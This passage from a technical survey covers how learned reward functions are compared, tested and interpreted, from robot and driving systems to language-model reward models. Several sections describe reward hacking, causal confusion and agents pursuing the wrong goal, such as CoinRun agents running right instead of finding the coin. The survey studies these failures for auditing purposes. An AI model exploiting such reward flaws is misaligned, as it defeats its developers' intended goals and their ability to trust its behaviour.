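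Outside such experiments, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned with different methods or data and trusting large groups more. This could reveal a faulty method, but rewards learned from the same flawed demonstrations might share the same mistake.

### Criticism of EPIC

The correction step pairs each state with randomly chosen ones, including states the machine couldn't reach in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has not been trained on such steps, so the value it assigns them is likely to be arbitrary.

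In their simulated robot arm, this put two learned rewards in the wrong order. With random movements, EPIC put the reward learned from comparisons at a distance of 0.165 from the true reward, and the reward learned from correct reward values at 0.182. But a policy trained on the first scored only 32.8, against 82.3 for the second. Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, uses a dynamics model to choose steps that are at least nearly possible. It ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, but the gap was too small to show how much worse the first policy was.

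DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment, so it is less able than EPIC to detect rewards that differ only under new conditions. It also works poorly if neighbouring steps all have nearly equal rewards, because errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

EPIC's mathematical guarantee is also restricted to policies that are optimal for the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward such a policy loses, but training often produces policies that are good but not optimal. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) therefore consider any two policies, and show that EPIC then gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst possible loss. Their family of measures gives both, and in their experiments it predicted the worst loss better than EPIC or DARD. Like DARD, it depends on the environment's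 dynamics.

### Changing what a reward network receives

A distance between rewards doesn't show what a learned reward responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, investigated this with *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the network's output. They then tested their guesses on images altered by hand.

In one test, a player moves around a grid to a goal block in one of two corners. The network receives an image from before each move and one from after it, and should output 1 if the player has just covered the goal and 0 otherwise. It needs the earlier image to locate the goal, because the player hides the block on reaching it. The saliency map showed that the output depended mostly on the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had simply learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible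 and 1 if none is. The altered images supported this. The output was close to 1 when the image had no goal, and close to 0 when it had two goals and the player was on one of them.

Despite the shortcut, a policy trained on this reward in a grid with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The learned reward was about 0 when the player reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. But if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, the policy would learn to go to that object instead. An engineer who finds the shortcut with this test still has to work out when it would cause harm.

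Reward networks trained on Atari games gave a similar result. In Seaquest, the network's output depended mostly on the score display and became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. Yet a policy trained on this noisier reward scored 540, which was 58% as much as one trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present. The most salient pixels were therefore a poor guide to how useful the reward was for training.

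Michaud and colleagues warn that such tests can create a false sense of security because they may miss problems. Researchers now use similar tests on language reward models by changing one property of an answer and comparing the scores. Engineers can also choose a more readable reward, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance, and instead explains rewards after training.

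### A driver model on a German motorway

Some self-driving systems use a learned reward to predict what other drivers will do. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) tested one such model from earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues. The model's reward has four features: keeping a preferred speed, staying near the lane centre, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars.

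The researchers took 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways and tried to learn separate weights for each. In 2,302 cases the calculation failed, usually because it tended towards rewarding drivers for departing from their preferred speed. They put the other 3,279 models back into the scenes they had learned from, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move:

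| Behaviour | Models | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% | 100% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

The models that changed lanes did so broadly as humans do, but with smaller safety margins. When they changed lanes, the average time gap to the car ahead was 0.85 seconds for the models and 1.05 seconds for the humans. The difference is statistically clear but small compared with the variation between drivers. Models that stayed in their lane tailgated the car ahead, whereas human drivers let the gap vary around a preferred distance.

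Siebinga and colleagues sorted the drives by type of behaviour before measuring such details. An average distance from the human's path, like the one the Crusher team used with held-out demonstrations, can be small even when the car would crash, because a path that hits a car in the next lane may be only a metre or so from a safe one.

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the feature for keeping away from other cars. It penalises entering a zone of fixed size around each car, which human drivers often do safely when changing lanes. The four features can explain this only if avoiding collisions has a low weight. With that weight, changing lanes still lowers the planner's reward, so the planner stays in its lane and eventually hits the car ahead. They suggest a feature based on the time until a collision instead of distance.

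However, the model planned only a fifth of a second ahead, during which a car at the average recorded speed travels about six metres. It might have reacted too late even with better features. The researchers left longer planning for future work, so the study doesn't establish how many of the crashes the features caused. It also doesn't show how a self-driving car that relied on these predictions would behave.

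### Explaining a single decision

In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) use a learned reward to explain why a driver acted as he did. Their program simulates the actions he could have taken and scores each outcome from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles what he actually did. It then finds weights that reproduce these scores from five measures, including the distance to the car ahead, speed and lane changes.

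To test whether another car influenced a driver, the program simulates the same scene without that car's action and plans again with the same weights. If the planned action changes enough, the program reports a causal link. In one of the researchers' examples, a red car caused a green car to slow down by overtaking, because the green car's driver prioritises safety.

The test used 115 motorway scenes, each with two cars close together in one lane and several unrelated cars. With the best nonzero threshold for how much the action must change, the method found 83.5% of the expected links. Its F₁ score, which also accounts for false alarms, was 0.768. An earlier version of the program that didn't use rewards had a higher F₁ score, so the main advantage of the learned weights is that they suggest a motive. But the test can't show that those motives were correct, because it checked only whether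 the program linked the right cars and had no information about what the drivers wanted.

In one failure, the program reported a link that was probably real, but the planned car veered off the road in both simulations. None of the five measures rewarded staying in a lane. The program's answer looked right, so the researchers could see the mistake only in the simulated drives.

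## Neural cost functions and driving policies with no explicit reward

Missing features caused many of the failures described so far, including the arm that carried a cup over a laptop and the driver model that ignored lanes. A neural network can reduce this problem by forming its own features from sensor data, so engineers don't have to think in advance of everything that matters. But they also lose the list of named features and their weights. What they can still inspect depends on how the network fits into the rest of the system.

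### Cost maps from a deep network

The maximum entropy method adjusts each weight according to the difference between the expert's feature totals and the model's. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a similar comparison can train a deep network. The network computes a reward for every square of a map, and a planning program works out how often the model would visit each square. Each parameter then changes in proportion to

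(expert's visits − model's expected visits) × effect of the parameter on the square's reward,

added up over all squares. If the expert crosses a square on 80% of trips and the model expects 30%, training raises that square's reward, and usually the rewards of similar squares too. A network with a single linear layer gives the original method, with one weight per feature.

In one simulated test, every square was red or blue, and its reward depended on the number of blue squares in the three-by-three block around it. The reward was positive for exactly four, negative for exactly five and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can represent this, because a fifth blue square lowers the reward and a sixth raises it again. The network recovered the pattern well, although the simulated expert chose 30% of its actions at random. Another test included colours that had no effect on the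 reward. The network still did well but overfitted slightly more than a competing method.

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) then applied the method to a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes in England. Thirteen people drove it over a year, producing more than 25,000 paths of about 15 metres each. The network received three values for each 25-centimetre square: the average height, the variation in height, and whether the square was visible to the laser scanners. The team's existing hand-made map treated squares with a large variation in height as obstacles and squares that were not visible as impassable.

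To compare the maps, the researchers added artificial paths that hit obstacles. For each map, they set a cost limit strict enough to reject all of these, then counted how many real, collision-free paths it also rejected:

| Cost map | Distance from drivers' paths | Real paths rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Standard network | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Network with pooling | 0.230 | 100% |
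| Multi-scale network | 0.200 | 20.6% |

Pooling merges the values of neighbouring squares, which helps where laser readings are sparse but loses the exact position of small objects. The network with pooling predicted the drivers' paths better than the hand-made map did, and its cost map looked smooth. But a limit strict enough to exclude every collision left the vehicle no path to take on that map. Someone who checked only the map's appearance and its average agreement with drivers would have missed this problem.

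Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested a 1-degree calibration error in the tilt of one scanner. The hand-made map then showed obstacles that didn't exist and rejected 97.1% of the real paths. The multi-scale network, which could learn from the recordings that people drove over this ground, rejected 52.5%. The researchers count this robustness as an advantage, which it is for driving. But the false obstacles make the fault obvious, whereas a network that compensates for the fault can hide it, much as Google's learned rewards cancelled the error about the gated road in Nottingham. The learned costs might then be wrong once someone fixed the scanner.

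All the learned maps blurred the costs around obstacles. People mostly drive along the middle of a path, so recordings of their driving contain little information about exactly where an obstacle begins. The researchers suggest adding artificial collisions to the training data.

### A cost that is worse than its policy

On a map, a program can work out the expected visits to every square. This is impractical for a robot arm with many joints and no reliable dynamics model. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimated the maximum entropy formula's sum over all paths from movements the robot actually made. Each sampled movement counts as

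exp(−cost) / probability of the movement under the current policy,

so a low-cost movement that the policy rarely makes counts heavily. The program alternates between collecting movements, updating the cost network and improving the policy. It ends with both a cost function and a policy.

The researchers taught a PR2 robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another, using 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task in which a person guided the arm. A hand-written cost for the dish task had made the robot move so aggressively that a plate cracked. The policy learned from demonstrations succeeded every time, as did new policies trained on the learned cost for other dish positions. In the pouring task, the policy learned together with the cost succeeded 84.7% of the time, but a new policy trained on a learned cost for a different cup position succeeded only 34% of the time.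 A simpler cost without a deep network failed completely, so pouring required the network even though its cost transferred poorly.

Finn and colleagues conclude that for hard tasks the learned cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. This is reasonable if the goal is only to have the robot get almonds into a cup. For a reviewer, though, the cost function may be a poor description of what the robot will do, and even of what it should do a short distance from the demonstrations.

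Plotting the cost over time during a demonstration wouldn't help much either. Training penalizes costs that don't fall as the movement progresses, so a falling curve partly reflects the engineers' assumption that costs should fall.

### Separating the goal from the route

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a learned reward that would still work when the environment changed. Their method trains a policy against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates whether an action came from the expert or from the policy:

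D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

where π is the probability that the policy takes the action and f is a learned score. If exp(f) is 0.6 and π is 0.2, D is 0.75, so the action looks more typical of the expert. Training then makes the policy take it more often.

Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. This is the same quantity as Lazzati and Metelli's reward centroid for a slightly random expert, and it transfers just as poorly. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two learned parts:

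f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The second part, h, is a potential-based shaping term, so it can account for the value of getting closer to the goal. The first part, g, depends only on the state and serves as the reward. The researchers prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, actions have predictable outcomes and the states are sufficiently connected.

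In a small maze, they moved a wall to block the expert's route. Only the state-only version consistently reached the goal, and its reward, plotted as a map, contained little shaping. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. Under a policy trained on the learned reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and a copied policy that had worked almost perfectly on the intact ant scored −58.8.

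On a running task with no change in the environment, the version with a state-only reward scored 891.9, while the version whose reward could also use actions scored 1,839.8. The transfer result may be fragile, since new policies did badly when Gleave and colleagues trained them from scratch on a state-only reward in a similar maze.

The copied policy came from GAIL, a method that uses a discriminator but doesn't recover a reward. At the end of ideal training, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so inspecting it would reveal no preferences.

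### Keeping part of a driving system readable

In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) used a neural network to find good actions in a highway simulator but kept the reward as a weighted sum of 208 features. Each feature recorded whether one of 13 sensors detected something at one of 16 distances. A plot of the weights showed that one side sensor got its highest weight at the shortest distance, because the expert liked to drive beside the wall. The features didn't distinguish a wall from a car, so the same weight would presumably reward driving just as close to another car. Distances that never occurred had a weight of zero.

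Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) also chose a weighted sum of named features in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, arguing that the features in guided cost learning are not interpretable and generalize poorly.

City driving involves so much sensor data that other engineers made the costs neural but displayed them. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, trained a network at Uber that receives laser measurements and a detailed map. It outputs the positions and expected movements of other vehicles, and a *cost volume*, which is a stack of cost maps with one for each future moment. The planner generates paths that the car can physically follow, adds up the costs along each, and picks the lowest:

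total cost = cost of position 1 at time 1 + cost of position 2 at time 2 + …

Suppose a cyclist is about to cross the road. The cost map for one second from now might assign 800 to the square ahead, and the map for three seconds from now might assign it 5, so a path that slows down and reaches the square later has a low cost. An engineer can look at both maps and see why the planner waited.

Zeng and colleagues trained a network to learn costs from human driving with a maximum margin loss, without cost labels. They added separate training on vehicle positions and movements, both to speed up learning and to produce readable outputs that help engineers understand failures. The detections and the costs come from separate branches of the network, so it could detect a car correctly and still assign a low cost to driving into it.

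Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* by computing costs explicitly from the network's predictions of which areas other road users will occupy, so that the costs agree with what an engineer sees. They report that their planner imitated people better than earlier planners and produced much safer paths. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) also uses a visible cost map, for cars with only cameras, and scores 1,000 template paths on it.

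### Readable costs over predicted behaviour

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, use a neural network for prediction rather than as the cost function. Their program generates 10 to 30 possible manoeuvres, and the network predicts how other road users would react to each. The program then scores the results with a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, jerk, the gap to the car ahead and predicted collisions.

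They compared this scorer with a neural network that received the same predictions. In 2,246 city scenes, the weighted sum ranked the human's choice among its top three manoeuvres 69.88% of the time, and the network did so 68.61% of the time. A difference this small could be chance, but there is no sign that readable weights made the planner worse. Both scorers chose among the same limited set of manoeuvres, so a more flexible scorer may have had little room to improve.

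The weights are only as informative as the predictions behind them. When a proposed manoeuvre was very unlike normal driving, the network sometimes predicted that other cars wouldn't react and would collide with it. In those cases, the collision feature reflects the network's mistake as well as the manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues also tested only whether the program made the same choice as the human. The car never drove on the result, so the test couldn't show whether small errors would build up.

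### A learned scorer behind a safety filter

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a maximum entropy planner onto the road. Their system, DriveIRL, was built at the self-driving company Motional and works in three steps:

1. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 paths along the route.
2. A safety filter removes any path that could leave the car without a safe way to continue, under stated assumptions about other road users.
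3. A network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one.

If the car brakes too late, engineers can check whether a better path was among the proposals, whether the filter removed it, or whether the network scored it too low.

The network computes one score between −1 and 1 for each of six kinds of information, such as the time to a collision, and adds the scores using learned weights. The weighted sum in Abbeel and Ng's simulator is similar, but in this network each score can also depend on the other kinds of information, so a "time to collision" score may partly reflect the speed limit.

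Phan-Minh and colleagues also trained the network without each kind of information in turn and tested it in simulation:

| Information removed | Safety score | Comfort score | Distance from human's path | Collision measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.840 | 2.290 | 0.001 |
| Time to collision | 0.865 | 0.790 | 2.679 | 0.055 |
| Maximum jerk | 0.863 | 0.825 | 2.201 | 0.001 |
| Car's past movement | 0.901 | 0.697 | 2.905 | 0.005 |

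Removing the jerk information brought the car closer to the human's path but lowered its safety score. An engineer who judged the reward only by how closely the car matched human driving would have preferred the less safe version. The simulated traffic replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the car, so the true safety scores are probably higher.

The researchers trained the system on about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas and tested it in heavy traffic on the Strip, where it dealt with cars cutting in and braking abruptly. The test shows that the system can handle such traffic, but it isn't enough to estimate how often the car would crash. The training data left out lane changes, so the network learned mainly to follow a lane and keep its distance.

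### Copying the brake light

A copied policy has no scores to compare, and it can predict the expert's actions well while making a serious mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the policy's camera can see the dashboard, the network can predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a policy that waits for the light won't brake. Covering the dashboard in the images would force the network to use the view of the road. *Causal confusion* is the mistake of relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

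The policy's own previous action can have the same effect as the light. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the car records ten frames a second. The driver's action changes only twice in 600 frames, so a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 99.7% of the time, but it would never start braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, which can arise when a policy sees a history of observations. Such a policy has a low error on recorded frames because the previous action is always the human's correct one. The failure appears only when the policy drives the car and the previous action is its own.

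In the remedy proposed in 2019, the program separates the observation into factors, trains a policy that can work with any subset of them, and then lets it act with different subsets to find out which factors it needs. With 10 factors there are 1,024 subsets, so the program has to choose its trials carefully. In the example, the policy would drive well without the light but not without the view of the road. In a real car, some of the trials would run policies that fail to brake. The researchers saw signs of causal confusion in ordinary imitation tasks, but they tested the remedy only in simpler settings where they had added the misleading factor themselves.

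Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene before the expert starts instead. In the brake-light example, an engineer could switch the light on at random at the start of each recording. If the driver's first action doesn't depend on the light, the program can hide it from the policy. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides anything that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and moving an arm to a target.

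Another remedy is DAgger, in which the learned policy acts, the expert says what he would have done in the situations it reached, and his answers are added to the training data. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, present DAgger as an answer to *covariate shift*, in which a policy's small errors take it into situations that the recordings don't cover. DAgger works even if nobody knows which factor is misleading, but it takes a lot of the expert's time.

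### Putting penalties back

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that even 30 million examples were not enough for plain behaviour cloning to handle complex driving. Their team at Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, used separate software to detect objects and control the car, so the network had to learn only where to drive.

The researchers therefore added losses that penalize undesirable events and encourage progress. Because an expert's recordings contain hardly any collisions, a collision penalty would have almost no effect on the original data, so they also altered some of the recorded drives. Experiments that removed individual changes supported the importance of each one, and the researchers also report that the model responded to the appropriate causes. The model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car.

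These penalties bring back much of a hand-written objective, but only during training. Engineers can read them and argue about their sizes, as they could with the weights of the simulated car. However, no planner adds up the penalties before each manoeuvre, so a large collision penalty doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will avoid a collision.

### Rewards that learn the wrong cause

Inferring a reward doesn't prevent causal confusion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that on three benchmark tasks, at least one involving a robot, rewards learned from people's comparisons failed to capture what caused their preferences and led to undesirable behaviour. Suppose people compare videos of a robot feeding someone, and the arm happens to move slowly in the better videos. The learned reward may then be higher for slow movement,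 and a policy trained on it may never deliver the food.

Unlike the earlier failures, which came from leaving out a feature, this one comes from including an unnecessary input. According to the 2022 study, engineers should therefore consider what to exclude from a reward network's input as well as what to include. Noisy or biased comparisons can also cause problems.

A confused reward can also produce competent behaviour with the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Their behaviour was consistent with both goals until the coin was moved.

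### Newer policies with language

According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), causal confusion remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Its examples include driving policies that take the car's speed as input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. So far, each version of the problem has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another.

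Researchers also disagree about the cause, and at least one earlier paper attributes the problem to covariate shift instead. If that is right, the policy lacks examples of recovering from its own errors, and engineers can collect them. But in the robot controller that the 2026 paper analyses, copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of extra data removes the shortcut.

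Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The same paper reports that these models are largely insensitive to changes in the wording, and that some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The instruction may therefore be of little help to an engineer inspecting the model, even though it is in plain language. A written explanation of a driving decision would need a similar test. If the explanation is that the car braked for a pedestrian, engineers can remove the pedestrian from the simulated scene and see whether the car still brakes.

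## Looking inside the reward models of language agents

Unlike a driving policy trained end to end, a language agent's reward model contains something like a readable list of how much each feature counts toward the reward, in the weights of its last layer. But the features have no names, and a typical reward model with eight billion parameters has 4,096 of them, compared with 15 for Abbeel and Ng's simulated car.

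*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model's score as compressing many criteria, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number. A valid proof and an invented argument may therefore get the same score, so an auditor wants to know what produced a score as well as whether the model ranks two answers correctly.

### Splitting a score by layer

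A reward model reads the prompt and answer as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An eight-billion-parameter model of the Llama family processes them in 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which processes the result. Every block adds its output to a running list of numbers called the hidden vector. The score is

r = w·h + b,

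where h is the final hidden vector at the last token, w the weights of the *reward head* (the last step of the network) and b a constant. Since h is the sum of everything the blocks have added, the score is also a sum, with one term for the input, one for each of the 64 blocks, and b. The split is exact, apart from a rescaling step just before the reward head.

Suppose the hidden vector had only three numbers, with weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 1, and b were 0:

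| Source | Added to the hidden vector | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 1, 0) | 0.8 |
| First block | (0, 2, 1) | 0.6 |
| Second block | (1, −1, 0.5) | 1.2 |
| Total | (3, 2, 1.5) | 2.6 |

An engineer can see that the second block contributed most. But the weight of 0.5 doesn't represent a specific trade-off, because nobody knows what the first number measures.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) combines this split with several other tests in a software library. Nadaf applied the library to two open reward models with eight billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Skywork-Reward has a single list of reward weights, but ArmoRM scores 19 attributes separately, so Nadaf averaged its 19 lists. The test data were about 695 pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

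One test computes a score after each layer by multiplying the hidden vector by w, as if the network ended there. In Skywork, the better answer's lead reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point 64% to 78% of the way through on average, depending on the kind of pair, and individual pairs varied much more. In both models, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the helpfulness, safety and correctness categories. A reviewer might conclude that the models' preferences are in their last few blocks.

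### When the split disagrees with an intervention

To check this, Nadaf ran the model on the better answer, replaced one block's output with what the same block had produced for the worse answer, and measured the change in the score. On a pair about helpfulness, the largest contributors in Skywork were the last three MLP blocks, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but replacing the late MLP blocks' outputs barely changed the score. The largest changes came from replacing the outputs of the first MLP block (30.31 points), the second MLP block (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09).

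Across all 64 blocks, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.445, so replacing the blocks that contributed more tended to have less effect. In the six tests, covering three qualities in each model, the correlation ranged from −0.445 to 0.125 and was negative in four. Each test used a single pair of answers, so the results show that the two measures can disagree badly, but not how often they do.

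Nadaf suggests that other paths through the network compensate for a changed late block, while nothing can make up for a changed early one. Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP block, however, because only the rescaling step and the reward head come after it. Perhaps this block adds a large but similar amount to both answers, so swapping the two outputs makes little difference. The large effects of the first blocks may not show that those blocks contain the model's preferences. They process the words themselves, so replacing their output is close to giving the model a different answer.

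The library can also look for a direction in the hidden vector that corresponds to a concept, by comparing texts that differ in that concept. In Skywork, six such directions all pointed partly the same way as the reward weights, and the direction for agreement was the most closely aligned. Adding a direction to the hidden vector raised the score in proportion to the amount added. For all six concepts, this effect was between 2.8 and 3 times the direction's alignment with the weights, which is what multiplying by the weights alone would produce. The intervention may therefore add little to what the alignment had already shown.

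The names of the directions are also doubtful. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, yet both raised the score. The agreement direction raised it most, but Skywork strongly penalised sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a separate test, which had only two pairs.

### Scores with names

A more direct way to get readable features is to train the network to predict ratings that have names. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, did this with ArmoRM. Its 19 outputs, or heads, predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which come from eight datasets. A second, smaller network reads the prompt and decides how much each head counts:

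score = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉.

Here r₁ is the first head's rating, corrected for length, and g₁ is its share. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks how to make a poison, and only the helpfulness and safety heads count. A detailed recipe gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a refusal gets 0.2 and 0.9. If the smaller network gives safety a share of 0.7, the recipe scores 0.34 and the refusal 0.69. If the request looks like chemistry homework and safety gets a share of only 0.1, the recipe scores 0.82 and the refusal 0.27. Both heads' scores are correct in both cases. Rosbach and colleagues' planner had only two sets of weights, but ArmoRM computes new shares for every prompt, so an auditor can't review them all in one table.

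The names didn't make the model less accurate. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters.

The meaning of the names is less clear. In the driving simulator, the feature "right lane" is 1 when the car is in the right lane, because a line of code checks its position. A head called "helpful" predicts the ratings that certain raters gave under that name, and it can base its predictions on anything in the answers that correlated with high ratings, such as length. Wang and colleagues found that most of their heads were highly correlated with verbosity. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero on a reference dataset.

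This correction only removes the average relationship in that dataset. A head could still score long answers higher on some prompts and short ones higher on others, and the correlation could return on answers unlike those in the data. Where a longer answer is more helpful, the correction may also remove part of what the head was supposed to measure.

### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, criticise attribute heads because each head is itself opaque and because rating answers on many attributes is expensive. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Ideally, each direction, called a sparse feature, responds to one recognisable thing. With their settings, a model built from an eight-billion-parameter Llama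 has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The score is the weighted sum of the active features, so a reviewer can list every term in it.

Nobody chose these features, so researchers have to work out what they mean. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model, the texts that activated each feature and asked for a description. GPT-4o labelled one feature, with a weight of −0.00088, "Harmful actions and advice". Its example texts mention stolen credit cards and deleting evidence of a hack. GPT-4o labelled another, with a weight of +0.00071, "Ethical considerations". One of its three printed examples is about promoting respect, and another warns against asking for sensitive information by email. The third invites the user to ask more questions, so the feature may partly reward a polite closing line. Each label is a guess from a handful of texts, so it is less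 certain than the sign and size of the weight, which are facts about the model.

The meaning of a feature may also have shifted during training. Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder and then trained the layers that feed into it on people's preferences. GPT-4o described the features only after this training, which helps, but the autoencoder had learned to separate them in a slightly different network.

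On RewardBench 2, an updated version of the benchmark, their best model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When they replaced the autoencoder with random starting values and retrained the same design, the score fell to 68.4, so the sparse features were useful for scoring as well as for interpreting the model. Two smaller versions built from a three-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 and 64.2.

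Other researchers add sparse features to existing models. *SAFER* (2025) finds features in a reward model's hidden vectors and keeps those rated most relevant to safety. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from the features of Google's language model Gemma 2. On a test of truthfulness, its most important features include one labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also one labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements", which has no obvious connection with truth.

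These methods are most useful if a small number of features explains most of the score. If explaining the score took thousands of features, a reviewer could have the full list and still be unable to check it. Nadaf proposes testing how many features ordinary reward models need, but hasn't yet done so.

### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor can also test a reward model without examining its internals, by trying every possible answer of a limited kind. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 contain about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, respectively.

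Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The two-billion-parameter model scored "LOVE" highest and gave some of its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes. The three-billion-parameter model scored "freedom" highest. Most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code, but the second-lowest went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think that words for minority groups appear unusually often in the rejected answers of the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

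The researchers also compared the models with visitors to a website who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The correlations they report imply that two reward models agreed about which of two items is better roughly 78% of the time on average, and that a reward model agreed with the visitors about 65% of the time. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd out of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but this gap is too large to dismiss as noise. ArmoRM's named attributes didn't prevent odd rankings either. Its top choice was the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

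More common words also tended to get higher scores, perhaps because the models were first trained to predict text. The evidence for this tendency is mixed. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, it remained in eight of the ten models when the question was about the worst thing ever, but in only two when it was about the best.

There are too many possible answers of several tokens to test them all, so the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. In the two-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, while "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text, scored 9.05. Under the sigmoid formula, the model predicts that people would prefer the version with asterisks 99% of the time. An engineer who looked only at ordinary answers would probably have missed this.

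This kind of search is complete, but only for one prompt and one length of answer. Language agents seldom answer in a single word, so a reward model's scores for such answers may be as arbitrary as a driving reward's values for steps no car could take. Christian and colleagues also say it is unclear how these scores affect a language model trained on them, because the penalty for drifting from its starting point limits how much the scores can change the model.

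### Inferring a reward from a trained model's answers

All of these methods require a reward model that the auditor can run, and most require access to its internal numbers. An auditor who has only the finished language model can instead use inverse reinforcement learning, treating the language model as the expert and its answers as demonstrations.

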